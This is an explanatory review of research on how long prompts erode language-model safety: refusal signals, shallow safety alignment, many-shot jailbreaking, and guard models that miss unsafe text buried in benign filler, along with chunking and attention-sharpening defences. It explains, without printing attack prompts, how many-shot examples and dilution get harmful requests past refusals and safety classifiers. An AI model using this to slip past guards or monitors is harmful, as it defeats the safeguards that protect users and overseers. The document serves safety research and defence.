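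The harmfulness direction may partly measure how an instruction ends. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated the measurement at the end of the instruction and found that the identity of the last token explained the result in 71 of 75 training runs. If the harmful examples tend to end differently from the harmless ones, for instance without a full stop, the direction will pick up that difference. After correcting for the last token, the researchers still found substantial agreement between models trained in the same way, so the direction probably captures more than punctuation. But a high reading at the end of the instruction doesn't prove that a model has represented harm.

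In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the directions for harm and refusal are close together in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and nearly unrelated in the late ones, and that they separate in five families of models. They also measured both signals in requests the model had failed to refuse. Some of these requests produced a strong harm signal but a weak refusal signal, while in others the harm signal itself was weak. A missing refusal can therefore mean that the model did not represent the harm. In many of these cases, the harm signal became strong again while the model was writing the harmful answer, too late to change it.

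### A decision in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why a signal that arrives late has so little effect. In a test with 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model without safety training already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening of an answer.

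Qi and colleagues tested whether training takes this shortcut by comparing the predictions of models with and without safety training at each token of a harmful answer. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. Human writers rarely produce training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When developers instead reward the model for its own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the later tokens of a harmful answer, so it gets no correction there.

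If whether a model refuses depends on the first few words of its reply, context can reverse the decision by changing the probabilities of those words only slightly. A model that always picks its most likely opening would go from refusing every time to never refusing if the probability of a refusal fell from 55 to 45 per cent.

How much of an answer safety training affects depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models also retain usable information about harm deep into an answer. Researchers could read this information by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at that marker indicated harm much more clearly than its state at the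 last ordinary word.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of the gap between representing harm and refusing. Kwon tested four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, using a manipulation that takes effect after the model has processed the request. Three of the models had refused nearly every harmful request and the fourth had refused 63 per cent, but under the manipulation none refused more than 5 per cent. Refusals then distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones no better than chance. Yet when the models answered harmful requests, a probe for harm still gave those requests average scores of 0.91 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for the requests they had refused.

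Those scores are less remarkable than they sound, because the probe reads the model's state at the end of the prompt, before the manipulation takes effect and can lower them. They do show that the models answered requests with a strong harm signal, not just borderline ones. The probe was also sensitive to wording, averaging only 0.49 on unsafe requests phrased differently from its training examples.

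To test whether the harm signal can cause a refusal, Kwon added the harm direction to the model's states during the answer. On requests not used to calculate the direction, refusals rose to 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for a random direction of the same size. In a separate comparison, adding it over the first half of a short stretch at the start of the answer restored as many refusals as adding it throughout, while adding it over the second half restored only 6 per cent. This is causal evidence that the start of the answer matters, although the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests. A comparison with a model without safety training suggests that ordinary text prediction outweighs the refusal. Kwon found little sign of a special mechanism that switches refusal off.

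### Where a long context could interfere

Kwon's prompts were short, and the manipulation could not affect how the model represented the request. A long document can if it comes before the request, because the model's state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A document placed after the request leaves the harm representation formed at the request unchanged, so any loss of refusal must arise later, when the model has to draw on the request from thousands of tokens away. A document placed before the request can also weaken the harm representation. A paired test with padding in both positions could distinguish these effects, provided that the researchers could read the model's internal states as well as its answers.

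The closest available measurement supports dilution. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured the refusal signal in Qwen3-14B with between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens of reasoning about an unrelated puzzle. The signal weakened as the reasoning grew longer, mostly in the late layers, while the signal for harmless requests hardly changed. They call this weakening "refusal dilution".

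The researchers set the length of the reasoning themselves, so they could show that adding reasoning weakens the refusal signal. They also showed that the signal can control behaviour, since adding the refusal direction cut the model's compliance with harmless requests from 94 to 1 per cent. It is less certain that the weaker signal explains why refusals become rarer. The two are correlated, but the artificial change was very large and doesn't show that the smaller natural one is enough to prevent a refusal. Switching off particular attention heads did affect refusals, which supports the idea that attention moves away from the harmful request. The harmless text was the model's own reasoning, however, and a document from a user may have a different effect.

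Refusal can also decline abruptly. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked a refusal score through the reasoning of several models. In models with poor safety training, the score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads that work against refusal. Disabling about 3 per cent of these heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 per cent in some tests, which is causal evidence for their role.

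The meaning of the high score before the drop is less clear. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to detect harm rather than the intention to refuse. In that case, the models may never have been heading towards a refusal. They may have represented the harm throughout their reasoning, and the probe may have stopped detecting it at the formatting tokens just before the answer.

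## Many examples in the prompt and what the model learns from them

Context can also weaken refusals by establishing a pattern. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with an English word, a language model will translate it without being told to. People use this ability, called in-context learning, to teach models new tasks. It becomes a problem when the examples show an assistant answering requests it should refuse.

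In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues measured how models respond to hundreds of such examples, or "shots". They tested five models, including Claude 2.0 and GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all five, and Anthropic had already added protections to its own systems, according to its summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). The study is now most useful for what it shows about in-context learning.

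With up to eight examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to at most 1.2 per cent of the requests in each of four categories, such as deception. With 205 examples, it did so for 39 to 73 per cent. Some behaviours took far fewer examples. When the examples showed an assistant insulting people who asked harmless questions, about eight were enough to make more than half of the replies insulting. OpenAI's test conversations about self-harm contain undesired replies from earlier models, and a handful of these may likewise affect one behaviour a lot and another hardly at all.

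### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a simple formula:

−E[log P] = C × n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer after n examples, and E is the average over many requests. The left-hand side is large when the answer is very unlikely and falls towards zero as it becomes certain. C sets the height of the curve at the start, α sets how quickly it falls, and K is the level it approaches as n grows. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and α is its steepness.

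As an invented example, suppose the harmful answer is a single word, C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. With 16 examples in the prompt, the right-hand side is 8 ÷ √16 = 2, so the probability of that answer is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. The table continues this example and shows what happens if training doubles C or reduces α.

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
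| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1.0% |

Doubling C makes the model look almost perfectly safe with one example, but four times as many examples bring the probability back to its previous level. Reducing α lowers the probability substantially with 256 examples, though it has no effect with only one. Raising K would also help, since with a K of 2 the probability could never exceed 14 per cent.

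Ordinary safety training had much the same effect as doubling C. Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during supervised training, in which a model imitates good replies, and during reinforcement learning, which rewards them. Both raised the curve's starting point without reducing its slope. A safety test with short prompts would have shown steady improvement, while the model still learned from harmful examples in the prompt as quickly as before. The higher starting point still helps, because a context window can hold only so many examples.

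The formula also describes harmless learning. On six ordinary tasks, including trivia and logic questions, the model from which Anthropic trained Claude 2.0 improved with more examples along curves of the same form. Larger models also tended to have steeper slopes, as one would expect if models pick up the harmful behaviour through the same general ability to learn from a prompt. The similar curves suggest a shared mechanism but don't prove one, because a power law can arise from different mechanisms, two of which the paper describes.

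### Examples as evidence

An answered harmful request in the prompt is evidence of how the assistant will reply to the next request, unlike a chapter of a novel. Suppose a model is continuing a conversation and has to predict whether the assistant in it answers everything or refuses harmful requests. An answered harmful request is much more likely if the assistant answers everything, so its likelihood ratio is well above 1, and each further example raises the odds that the assistant will answer the next request too.

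The examples are good evidence about what text comes next, which is what a language model first learns to predict, but they are irrelevant to whether the last request is dangerous. A model that continues the pattern has learned something correct about the conversation but used it for a decision that should depend on the danger of the request. Filler text, by contrast, could weaken a refusal without the model learning anything from it.

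On this account, safety training lowers the model's initial odds that an assistant will answer any request, and examples in the prompt raise them. Suppose the initial odds are 1 to a million and each example doubles them. Twenty examples make the odds about even. If more training lowers the initial odds to 1 to a billion, an ideal learner needs ten more examples. Real models give later examples less weight than earlier ones, so after the same training they should need more than ten extra examples.

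Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a learning curve from this idea and compared it with the power law on seven models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The average errors were almost the same, 0.163 for the Bayesian curve and 0.168 for the power law. Instruction training lowered the initial probability of unsafe behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B but did not stop the model from picking it up from examples. Arora and colleagues do not claim to prove that models reason this way, since other formulas fit equally well.

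*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) presents a related model of accumulating evidence, which predicts that behaviour changes slowly at first, then shifts suddenly, then levels off. The researchers tested it on yes-or-no questions about traits that safety training discourages, such as narcissism. Its predictions correlated at r = 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour on data left out of the fitting. Those data came from the same sets of questions, so this was an easier test than predicting a new behaviour. The researchers also changed the language model's internal states, as in the experiments on refusal directions, and this moved the point of the sudden shift as if it had changed the initial odds.

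Averaging evidence, like adding it up, would produce such curves. Anil and colleagues describe a toy model in which one attention head takes the plain average of the information from all the examples. As the number of examples grows, the average becomes less noisy, and the chance of a harmful answer approaches its limit along a power law. The toy model can't explain why larger models learn faster, because its α is always 1. But it shows that we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether a model adds evidence or averages it, the same question that the bead experiments raised about people.

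### Learning or length

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that in open Llama and Qwen models, the length of the text mattered more than the number or content of the examples. Even repeated or meaningless text made harmful answers more common, which shouldn't happen if examples work only as evidence. Learning therefore can't explain every failure with a long list of examples, and a test that varies only their number may partly measure the same weakness that padding without examples exposes. But most of these tests also instructed the model to misbehave, so the extra text may have weakened its resistance to that instruction.

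Length can't be the whole explanation either. In the Anthropic study, examples from a single category of harm did not make Claude 2.0 answer requests about deception, but the same number of examples from a mixture of other categories did. The model seems to have learned a narrow rule from the single-category examples.

*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) reports the most direct test. Its prompts combined examples of the assistant helping with ordinary requests and examples of it helping with harmful ones, and each prompt ended with one of 1,404 new harmful requests. If models simply learn that the assistant always complies, both kinds of example should have the same effect.

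Dai and Patel kept the total number of examples fixed at values from 4 to 128 and varied the share that were harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with that share. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, whatever the share. Dai and Patel capped the length of each example but did not make all examples equally long, so they controlled for length well but not exactly.

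### What harmless examples do

The next test kept the number of harmful examples fixed at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones in front of them. The harmless examples should make no difference to a model that adds up evidence. An assistant that refuses harmful requests and one that answers everything would both help with an ordinary question, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

To measure the effect, Dai and Patel fitted this equation to the results for each model:

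log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(harmful examples + 1) + β₂ log(harmless examples + 1)

A negative β₂ means that harmless examples make the model less likely to answer the harmful request. The last column of the table expresses β₂ as the change in the odds of answering when the number of harmless examples rises from 0 to 32.

| Model | β₂ | Odds of compliance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.50 |
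| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |

Of the four models, only OLMo fits the prediction for adding evidence. In Gemma and Llama, harmless examples roughly halved the odds of a harmful answer. Dai and Patel suggest that these examples cue the models' usual role as a helpful and harmless assistant, even though they have nothing to do with safety.

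Averaging would also explain the result. If a model averages over its examples, each harmless one reduces the influence of the harmful ones, just as irrelevant facts about a student pulled people's predictions towards the middle. Here the dilution favours safety, because it weakens the evidence for complying. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Both are compatible with the finding that agents refused more often after routine tasks, although those agents had seen no harmful examples.

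The small increase in GPT-OSS may be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.011, but the calculation treated about 42,000 responses as independent when they came from only 1,404 requests. As with repeated runs of one medical scenario, this can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is. The effects in Gemma and Llama are much larger and are unlikely to disappear in a calculation that accounts for multiple responses to the same request.

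The order of the examples mattered too. With equal numbers of each kind, Gemma's compliance rate was 35 percentage points higher when the harmful examples came later. The gap was about 19 points for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Neither simple adding nor simple averaging predicts this, since reordering numbers doesn't change their sum or average. A model might still add or average its evidence while giving later examples more weight.

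Models can also learn one feature of the examples without adopting another. Dai and Patel began every example reply with the same few words. Llama copied a neutral opening in 86.9 per cent of its refusals. When the opening was an offer to help, Llama still used it in 51.5 per cent of its refusals, so it often agreed to help and then declined. The work on shallow safety alignment found that the first few words of a reply strongly influence whether a model refuses, but Llama can evidently still refuse after offering to help. Gemma used the offer in only 0.1 per cent of its refusals, compared with 52.1 per cent of its compliant answers.

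### The stage of training that made a difference

OLMo's developers have published versions of the model from between training stages, so Dai and Patel could test when harmless examples stopped having an effect. After supervised training, β₂ was +0.092, which means that adding 32 harmless examples to a prompt that also contained harmful ones would raise the odds of a harmful answer by about 38 per cent. This suggests that the model had learned general cooperation from the harmless examples.

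The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. After DPO, β₂ was −0.011, not significantly different from zero. A final stage of reinforcement learning reduced compliance overall but left β₂ almost unchanged.

Preference training may help because it contrasts good and bad replies, so a model can learn that helping with one request is no reason to help with another. This explanation is plausible but based on only one model family, and the improvement could come from the data used at that stage rather than the method. The improvement was also limited to harmless examples, and the finished OLMo model still complied more often as the share of harmful examples grew.

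### Changing the prompt as a defence

Shortening the context window would be the simplest complete defence, but Anthropic wanted one that kept the benefits of long inputs. Anil and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. With 205 harmful examples in the prompt, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 61 per cent of the time. Adding 20 examples of refusals before the harmful examples reduced this only to 54 per cent, while adding a written warning before and after the user's text reduced it to 2 per cent.

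The refusals had a weak effect, as we would expect if models learn from examples, since there were ten times as many harmful examples and they came later. The warning's effect is harder to explain by counting examples. It may have worked because it told the model to disregard the pattern, or because one copy came at the end, where text has the most influence. Testing each copy separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

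The researchers did not test whether the warning has side effects. A model that receives it with every message might refuse more harmless requests or become less willing to follow legitimate examples, such as a company's sample replies to customers.

### Training against harmful examples

Anil and colleagues also trained models to reply properly after up to ten harmful examples, then tested them with up to 30. The starting point rose again, but the slope stayed the same. Anthropic wrote that this "merely delayed" the harmful answers. Because the learning curves for harmful and harmless tasks looked so similar, the researchers worried that a fix that worked might also damage useful in-context learning.

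In their own results, harmless examples no longer made good replies more likely after supervised training of this kind, but the reason is unclear. The model might have become worse at learning from examples, or it might already have known how to give those replies. A fairer test needs a task that the model can do only by learning from the examples.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) included such a test and got much better results. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 items: lists of harmful examples followed by a proper reply, ordinary conversations, and number sequences to preserve in-context learning. They also tried stripping the user's text of the special markers that separate chat turns, which makes a list of examples look less like a real conversation. The table shows the share of replies that an AI judge rated appropriate after the longest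 lists, which had 28 examples in the third set and 48 in the others.

| Test set | Original model | Markers removed | Extra training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

The training also flattened the slope, which the 2024 attempts had failed to do. Ackerman and Panickssery think this is because their training data included example lists both with and without the usual markers. They are more cautious about removing the markers, since a small model may resist unfamiliar formats only because it can't make sense of them. In the 2024 study, changing the format of the examples changed the starting point but not the slope.

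The training seems to do little harm to in-context learning. The researchers gave the model rows of ones and zeros, each followed by the words "odd" and "even" in the matching order, with no instructions. The trained model learned the rule as well as the original did. It also refused fewer harmless requests and scored about the same on a standard test of conversation (7.73 out of 10, against 7.85 for the original). In long, harmless chats, however, two AI judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one. They rated the trained model's replies acceptable, and the replies seem to differ in style, with the trained model using fewer lists and explaining less.

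These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters and prompts of at most 8,192 tokens. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope flattened but did not disappear, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers would start to appear at around 256 examples. That would take about 32,000 tokens, which is four times the limit in these tests but well within the model's context window.

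## Guard models that miss unsafe text inside long benign text

Many products use a guard model as a second safeguard alongside the language model's own refusals. Developers train guard models mostly on short texts, so a long context could weaken both safeguards. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 guard models in *LongGuard* and found that nearly all miss far more unsafe text when it is inside a long harmless document.

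### One unsafe passage in thousands of words

Chen and colleagues collected about 15,200 short prompts and replies, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe", from 17 public test sets. They inserted each one into neutral Wikipedia text to make a document of 256 to 32,768 words. The inserted text came at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. Each prompt or reply appeared once in random Wikipedia text and once in text on a similar subject, which made 30,400 documents. To keep the filler harmless, the researchers discarded any Wikipedia text that at least one of a set of guard models flagged.

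Two of the models have a strict and a loose setting, so there were 15 configurations. Unsafe recall fell by an average of 50.1 percentage points between the shortest and longest documents. The table shows six of the configurations. Safe recall is the share of safe texts that the guard labels safe, or 100 per cent minus the false positive rate.

| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, shortest to longest |
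|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% to 79.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% to 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 84.8% to 95.3% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 92.6% to 98.6% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.8% to 100.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% to 56.9% |

Average safe recall changed by only 1.3 points, because rises in 11 configurations largely offset falls in the other four. Chen and colleagues describe the change as a fall, but the figures for the individual guards average out to a rise. Safe recall rose in the 11 because the guards became more inclined to call everything safe. ShieldGemma labelled all of the longest documents safe. The four configurations where it fell all produced many answers at the longest length that the researchers could not read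 as a verdict and therefore counted as errors.

Lowering the threshold would not fully fix these guards, because they also became worse at distinguishing unsafe texts from safe ones. Qwen3Guard's false positive rate fell from about 15 to 5 per cent, while its unsafe recall fell from 88 to 33 per cent. If its risk scores for safe and unsafe texts followed bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold enough to cause that drop in false positives would have lowered recall only to about 70 per cent.

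It isn't clear why GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was so robust. It was the largest guard tested and it reasons before it answers, but two other guards that reason, GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning, lost 44 and 63 points. Larger general models also have this problem. Martin and Roger report in *Classifier Context Rot* that frontier models used as classifiers miss a coding agent's dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts.

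### Separating dilution from length

As a document grows, the unsafe passage makes up a smaller share of it, and the guard has more text to process. Chen and colleagues separated these two changes with a second set of documents, which they filled by repeating the unsafe passage. These documents contain no benign text to dilute the passage, so any loss of recall must have another cause.

| Document | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Fall |
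|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage surrounded by harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Unsafe passage repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

If the two effects are additive, length accounts for about a third of the fall and dilution for the rest. The length effect includes technical limits. For example, WildGuard's base model has a context window of about 32,000 tokens, which is too small for the longest documents.

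The split is rough because repeating the passage does more than remove the filler. It also gives the guard hundreds of chances to detect the passage, including at the start and end of the document, where guards detected a single passage most often. In prompts of 16,384 words, recall was 31 points higher for a passage at either end than for one in the middle. Length alone may therefore reduce recall more for a single passage than it did for the repeated one. A guard might also flag the repeated text because so much repetition is very odd.

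Chen and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence for dilution. When the unsafe passage made up at least half of the document, the guards caught 73.7 per cent of unsafe prompts and 83.5 per cent of unsafe replies. When it made up less than 0.5 per cent, they caught 31.7 and 33.6 per cent. But a passage can make up so little of a document only if the document is long, so this comparison again mixes the effects of dilution and length.

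Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, saw a similar decline in three small general models. They gave the models numbered lists of up to 200 sentences and asked which ones were toxic, offensive or hateful. When they added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. The models still listed about the right number of sentences, so they seem to have estimated the amount of harmful content reasonably well without locating it accurately. The test did not control for input length.

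### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues propose that the harmless text draws attention away from the unsafe passage. The softmax function, which converts attention scores into weights, gives a token with score s the weight

weight = e^s ÷ (sum of e^s over all tokens)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unsafe passage has 50 tokens that each score 3, and that every harmless token scores 0. Since e³ is about 20 and e⁰ is 1, each unsafe token has a weight of about 20 and each harmless token a weight of 1, which gives the passage a total weight of about 1,000. With 250 harmless tokens, the passage gets 80 per cent of the attention. With 2,500 it gets 29 per cent, and with 40,000 it gets 2.4 per cent.

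To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers measured attention in six guards at the last token of the input, where the guard computes its verdict. Attention from this token to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and the longest documents. That fall is modest given a 128-fold increase in length, so attention was still concentrated on the passage to a considerable extent.

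The next step in the proposed chain is the margin, the guard's score for the answer "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". The guard answers "unsafe" when the margin is positive. In all six guards the average margin shrank as the filler got longer, and in several guards the margin became negative for many unsafe documents.

Across the six guards and eight lengths, attention, margin and recall rose and fell together. After correction for length, the partial correlations were 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. These 48 data points come from only six models, three of which share a base model, so they are much less informative than 48 independent observations. Chen and colleagues call the result consistent with the chain but not proof of it.

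When the unsafe passage filled the whole document, attention to it rose with length and the margin held steady in most of the six guards. This fits the theory that filler causes the loss of attention, but it also means the theory can't explain the 17.9 points that the 13 guards lost on those documents.

The same kind of dilution occurs in tasks unrelated to safety. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to name the one document in its prompt that answers a question. With 500 documents in the prompt, the right one typically supplied 91 per cent of the output of a key attention layer. With 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, it supplied 1 per cent, and the model almost never named it. At 5,000 documents, at least one attention head in that layer still ranked the right document first for 33 per cent of the questions,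 but the model named it for only 18.8 per cent, so some of the information inside the model didn't reach the answer.

### How far the interventions establish cause

Chen and colleagues tested whether the loss of attention causes the missed detections by changing what the guards could attend to in documents of 8,192 words or more. With the full text visible, the six guards caught 47.8 per cent of the unsafe documents. When the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage and the guard's own instructions, the guards caught 70.2 per cent. When the researchers instead showed an equal amount of random filler, the guards answered "unsafe" 24.0 per cent of the time.

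The rise to 70.2 per cent is good evidence that the filler prevents detection, since the unsafe passage did not change. It doesn't show whether the filler does this by competing for attention or by adding length, because hiding the filler removes both. The 24.0 per cent figure is a false positive rate, because the inputs behind it contained no unsafe passage, so it doesn't support Chen and colleagues' claim that a shorter input alone doesn't help. A more informative control would keep the unsafe passage visible and hide different amounts of the filler.

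A second intervention tested attention more directly. A small number of attention heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, concentrate on the unsafe passage at every length. The 5 per cent of heads that attend to it most account for 28 to 52 per cent of the attention it receives. The same heads tend to pick out the passage in the general models that developers turned into guards, so guard training seems to have strengthened an existing ability.

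The researchers selected the 5 per cent of attention heads that singled out the unsafe passage most consistently and multiplied their attention to it by two, four and eight. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. More attention to the unsafe passage therefore makes a guard more likely to flag it, but even the largest change recovered less than a third of the 22.4 points that the guards gained when the filler was hidden. The rest may depend on the other 95 per cent of heads or on something other than attention.

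### Judging chunks separately

If dilution is the main problem, the simplest remedy is chunked checking, in which software splits the document into pieces of, say, 256 words and the guard judges each piece separately. The document counts as unsafe if any piece does. Some developers already recommend this. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the guide to a small classifier that detects attempts to manipulate a model, advises splitting prompts longer than the classifier's 512-token window into segments and scanning them in parallel.

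Chen and colleagues ran each guard on the whole document first and checked it in chunks only if the guard answered "safe". They chose the chunk size, or no chunking, separately for each guard, document length and type of text. On five sets of long texts, this raised the average score of six guards from 61.8 to 83.6. The score is unsafe recall on two of the sets and F1 on the other three. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. A single fixed chunk size would have raised the average almost as much, to 82.2.

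Splitting the text into chunks helped the worst-performing guards most. Two Nemotron guards gained 40 points each, while Qwen3Guard gained 1.8 and PolyGuard's average did not improve. YuFeng-XGuard also had a gain that had little to do with dilution. It had caught only 10.6 per cent of prompts that contained many harmful examples, because the examples disrupted the format of its answers and made 88 per cent of those answers unreadable. It caught all of these prompts when they were split into chunks. This suggests that in-context learning can disable a guard as well as the model it protects.

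Chunked checking raises false alarms, because every piece is another opportunity for an error. If the guard wrongly flags each harmless chunk with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N chunks is

1 − (1 − f)^N

On the Wikipedia documents, the false positive rate rose from 16.9 per cent without chunks to 29.4 per cent with the chosen chunk sizes. With a fixed chunk size, the rate could be much higher. For documents of 32,768 words, it was 34.9 per cent with 512-word chunks and 75.5 per cent with 64-word chunks.

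Real documents would probably cause more false alarms than these test documents. The guards wrongly flagged 14.2 per cent of the shortest safe documents, which they judged as a single chunk, and 34.9 per cent of those with 64 chunks. This implies that each additional chunk of filler had only about a 0.4 per cent chance of being flagged. The chance was this low because the researchers had removed everything from the filler that a guard might flag. In a long news archive or a crime novel, that chance could easily be 2 per cent, and 73 per cent of harmless documents with 64 chunks would then raise an alarm.

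The extra computation is more manageable. The guards processed 1.4 times as many tokens as before for the shortest documents and 2.9 times as many for the longest.

### Sharpening selected attention heads

The other remedy keeps the document whole and changes the guard. Before the softmax step, the researchers divide the scores in the selected heads by a number below 1, called the temperature. This widens the gap between high and low scores. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the unsafe passage's score from 3 to 6, which raises its share of the attention from 2.4 to 34 per cent when there are 40,000 harmless tokens. Unlike the eightfold multiplication, this method doesn't require knowing where the unsafe passage is.

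Sharpening raised the average score by 12.6 points, a little over half the gain from chunked checking. It caused fewer false alarms on the Wikipedia documents (21.9 per cent) and increased the number of tokens by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. But it requires access to the guard's internal workings, so customers who can reach a guard only through a company's service can't use sharpening.

Sharpening favours the tokens with the highest scores, which may not be in the unsafe passage. If 100 of the 2,500 filler tokens in the example scored 4, the same change would cut the passage's share from 11 to 6 per cent. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) notes more generally that extreme sharpening lowers accuracy when the right item doesn't have the top score. Consistent with this, when Chen and colleagues sharpened a tenth of the heads, a temperature of 0.1 gave worse results than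 0.5 at every length, and worse results than no sharpening for the shortest documents.

A fixed temperature also only postpones dilution, since enough filler will eventually outweigh any fixed advantage. One solution is to sharpen more as the text grows. Suppose one relevant token scores Δ above each of N others. If the model multiplies all its scores by s × log N, where s is a constant, the weight of the relevant token becomes

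1 ÷ (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

As long as sΔ is greater than 1, this weight no longer shrinks as N increases. Gollapudi and colleagues trained their retrieval model with this adjustment, and its success rate with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2 per cent to roughly 17 per cent. The right document's share of the attention in the key layer rose tenfold, but only to 1.9 per cent. In their model, the gap in scores narrowed as the number of documents grew, which the formula doesn't account for.

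### Risks spread over several passages

One clear advantage of sharpening over chunking is that the guard still processes the whole text. For example, a user might mention early in a conversation that the neighbours are away until Sunday, then ask much later how to open a sash window quietly from outside. Neither message is alarming alone, so a guard that judges them in separate chunks has no basis for flagging either.

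OpenAI's training on warning signs that emerge gradually is meant to handle such cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a classifier that evaluates each part of a reply in the context of the full conversation, because some replies look harmless in isolation.

Chen and colleagues' procedure still checks the whole document once, but this is the check that fails in long texts. Overlapping chunks would catch a passage split across a boundary, but not two sentences thousands of words apart that are unsafe only in combination. Their tests can't measure how often chunked checking misses such combinations, because each unsafe document was built around a single passage that was unsafe by itself. The 21.8-point gain is therefore an estimate for the kind of danger the method is best suited to detect.

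### Other filler and natural documents

The decline is not peculiar to Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six guards with three other kinds of filler.

| Filler | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | F1 gain from chunks | F1 gain from sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 68.7% | 27.3% | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| Computer code | 83.7% | 49.0% | 12.1 | 8.6 |
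| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% | 16.7 | 10.5 |

Recall fell furthest in conversations, which are the closest of the three to what a chatbot's guard normally processes. The subject of the filler made a smaller difference. Recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with English Wikipedia text on a similar subject than with random text. In arithmetic and medical questions, similar material did more harm than unrelated material, but the similar material suggested a wrong answer. Filler about the same dangerous subject may instead help the guard detect the danger.

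All these documents are artificial, made by inserting an unsafe passage into unrelated text. In natural documents, harmful content may be spread throughout. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studied long prompts from an existing safety dataset and found that their first, middle and last parts were about equally good evidence of harm. Dilution should be a smaller problem in such prompts, but the guard the paper tested still did badly.

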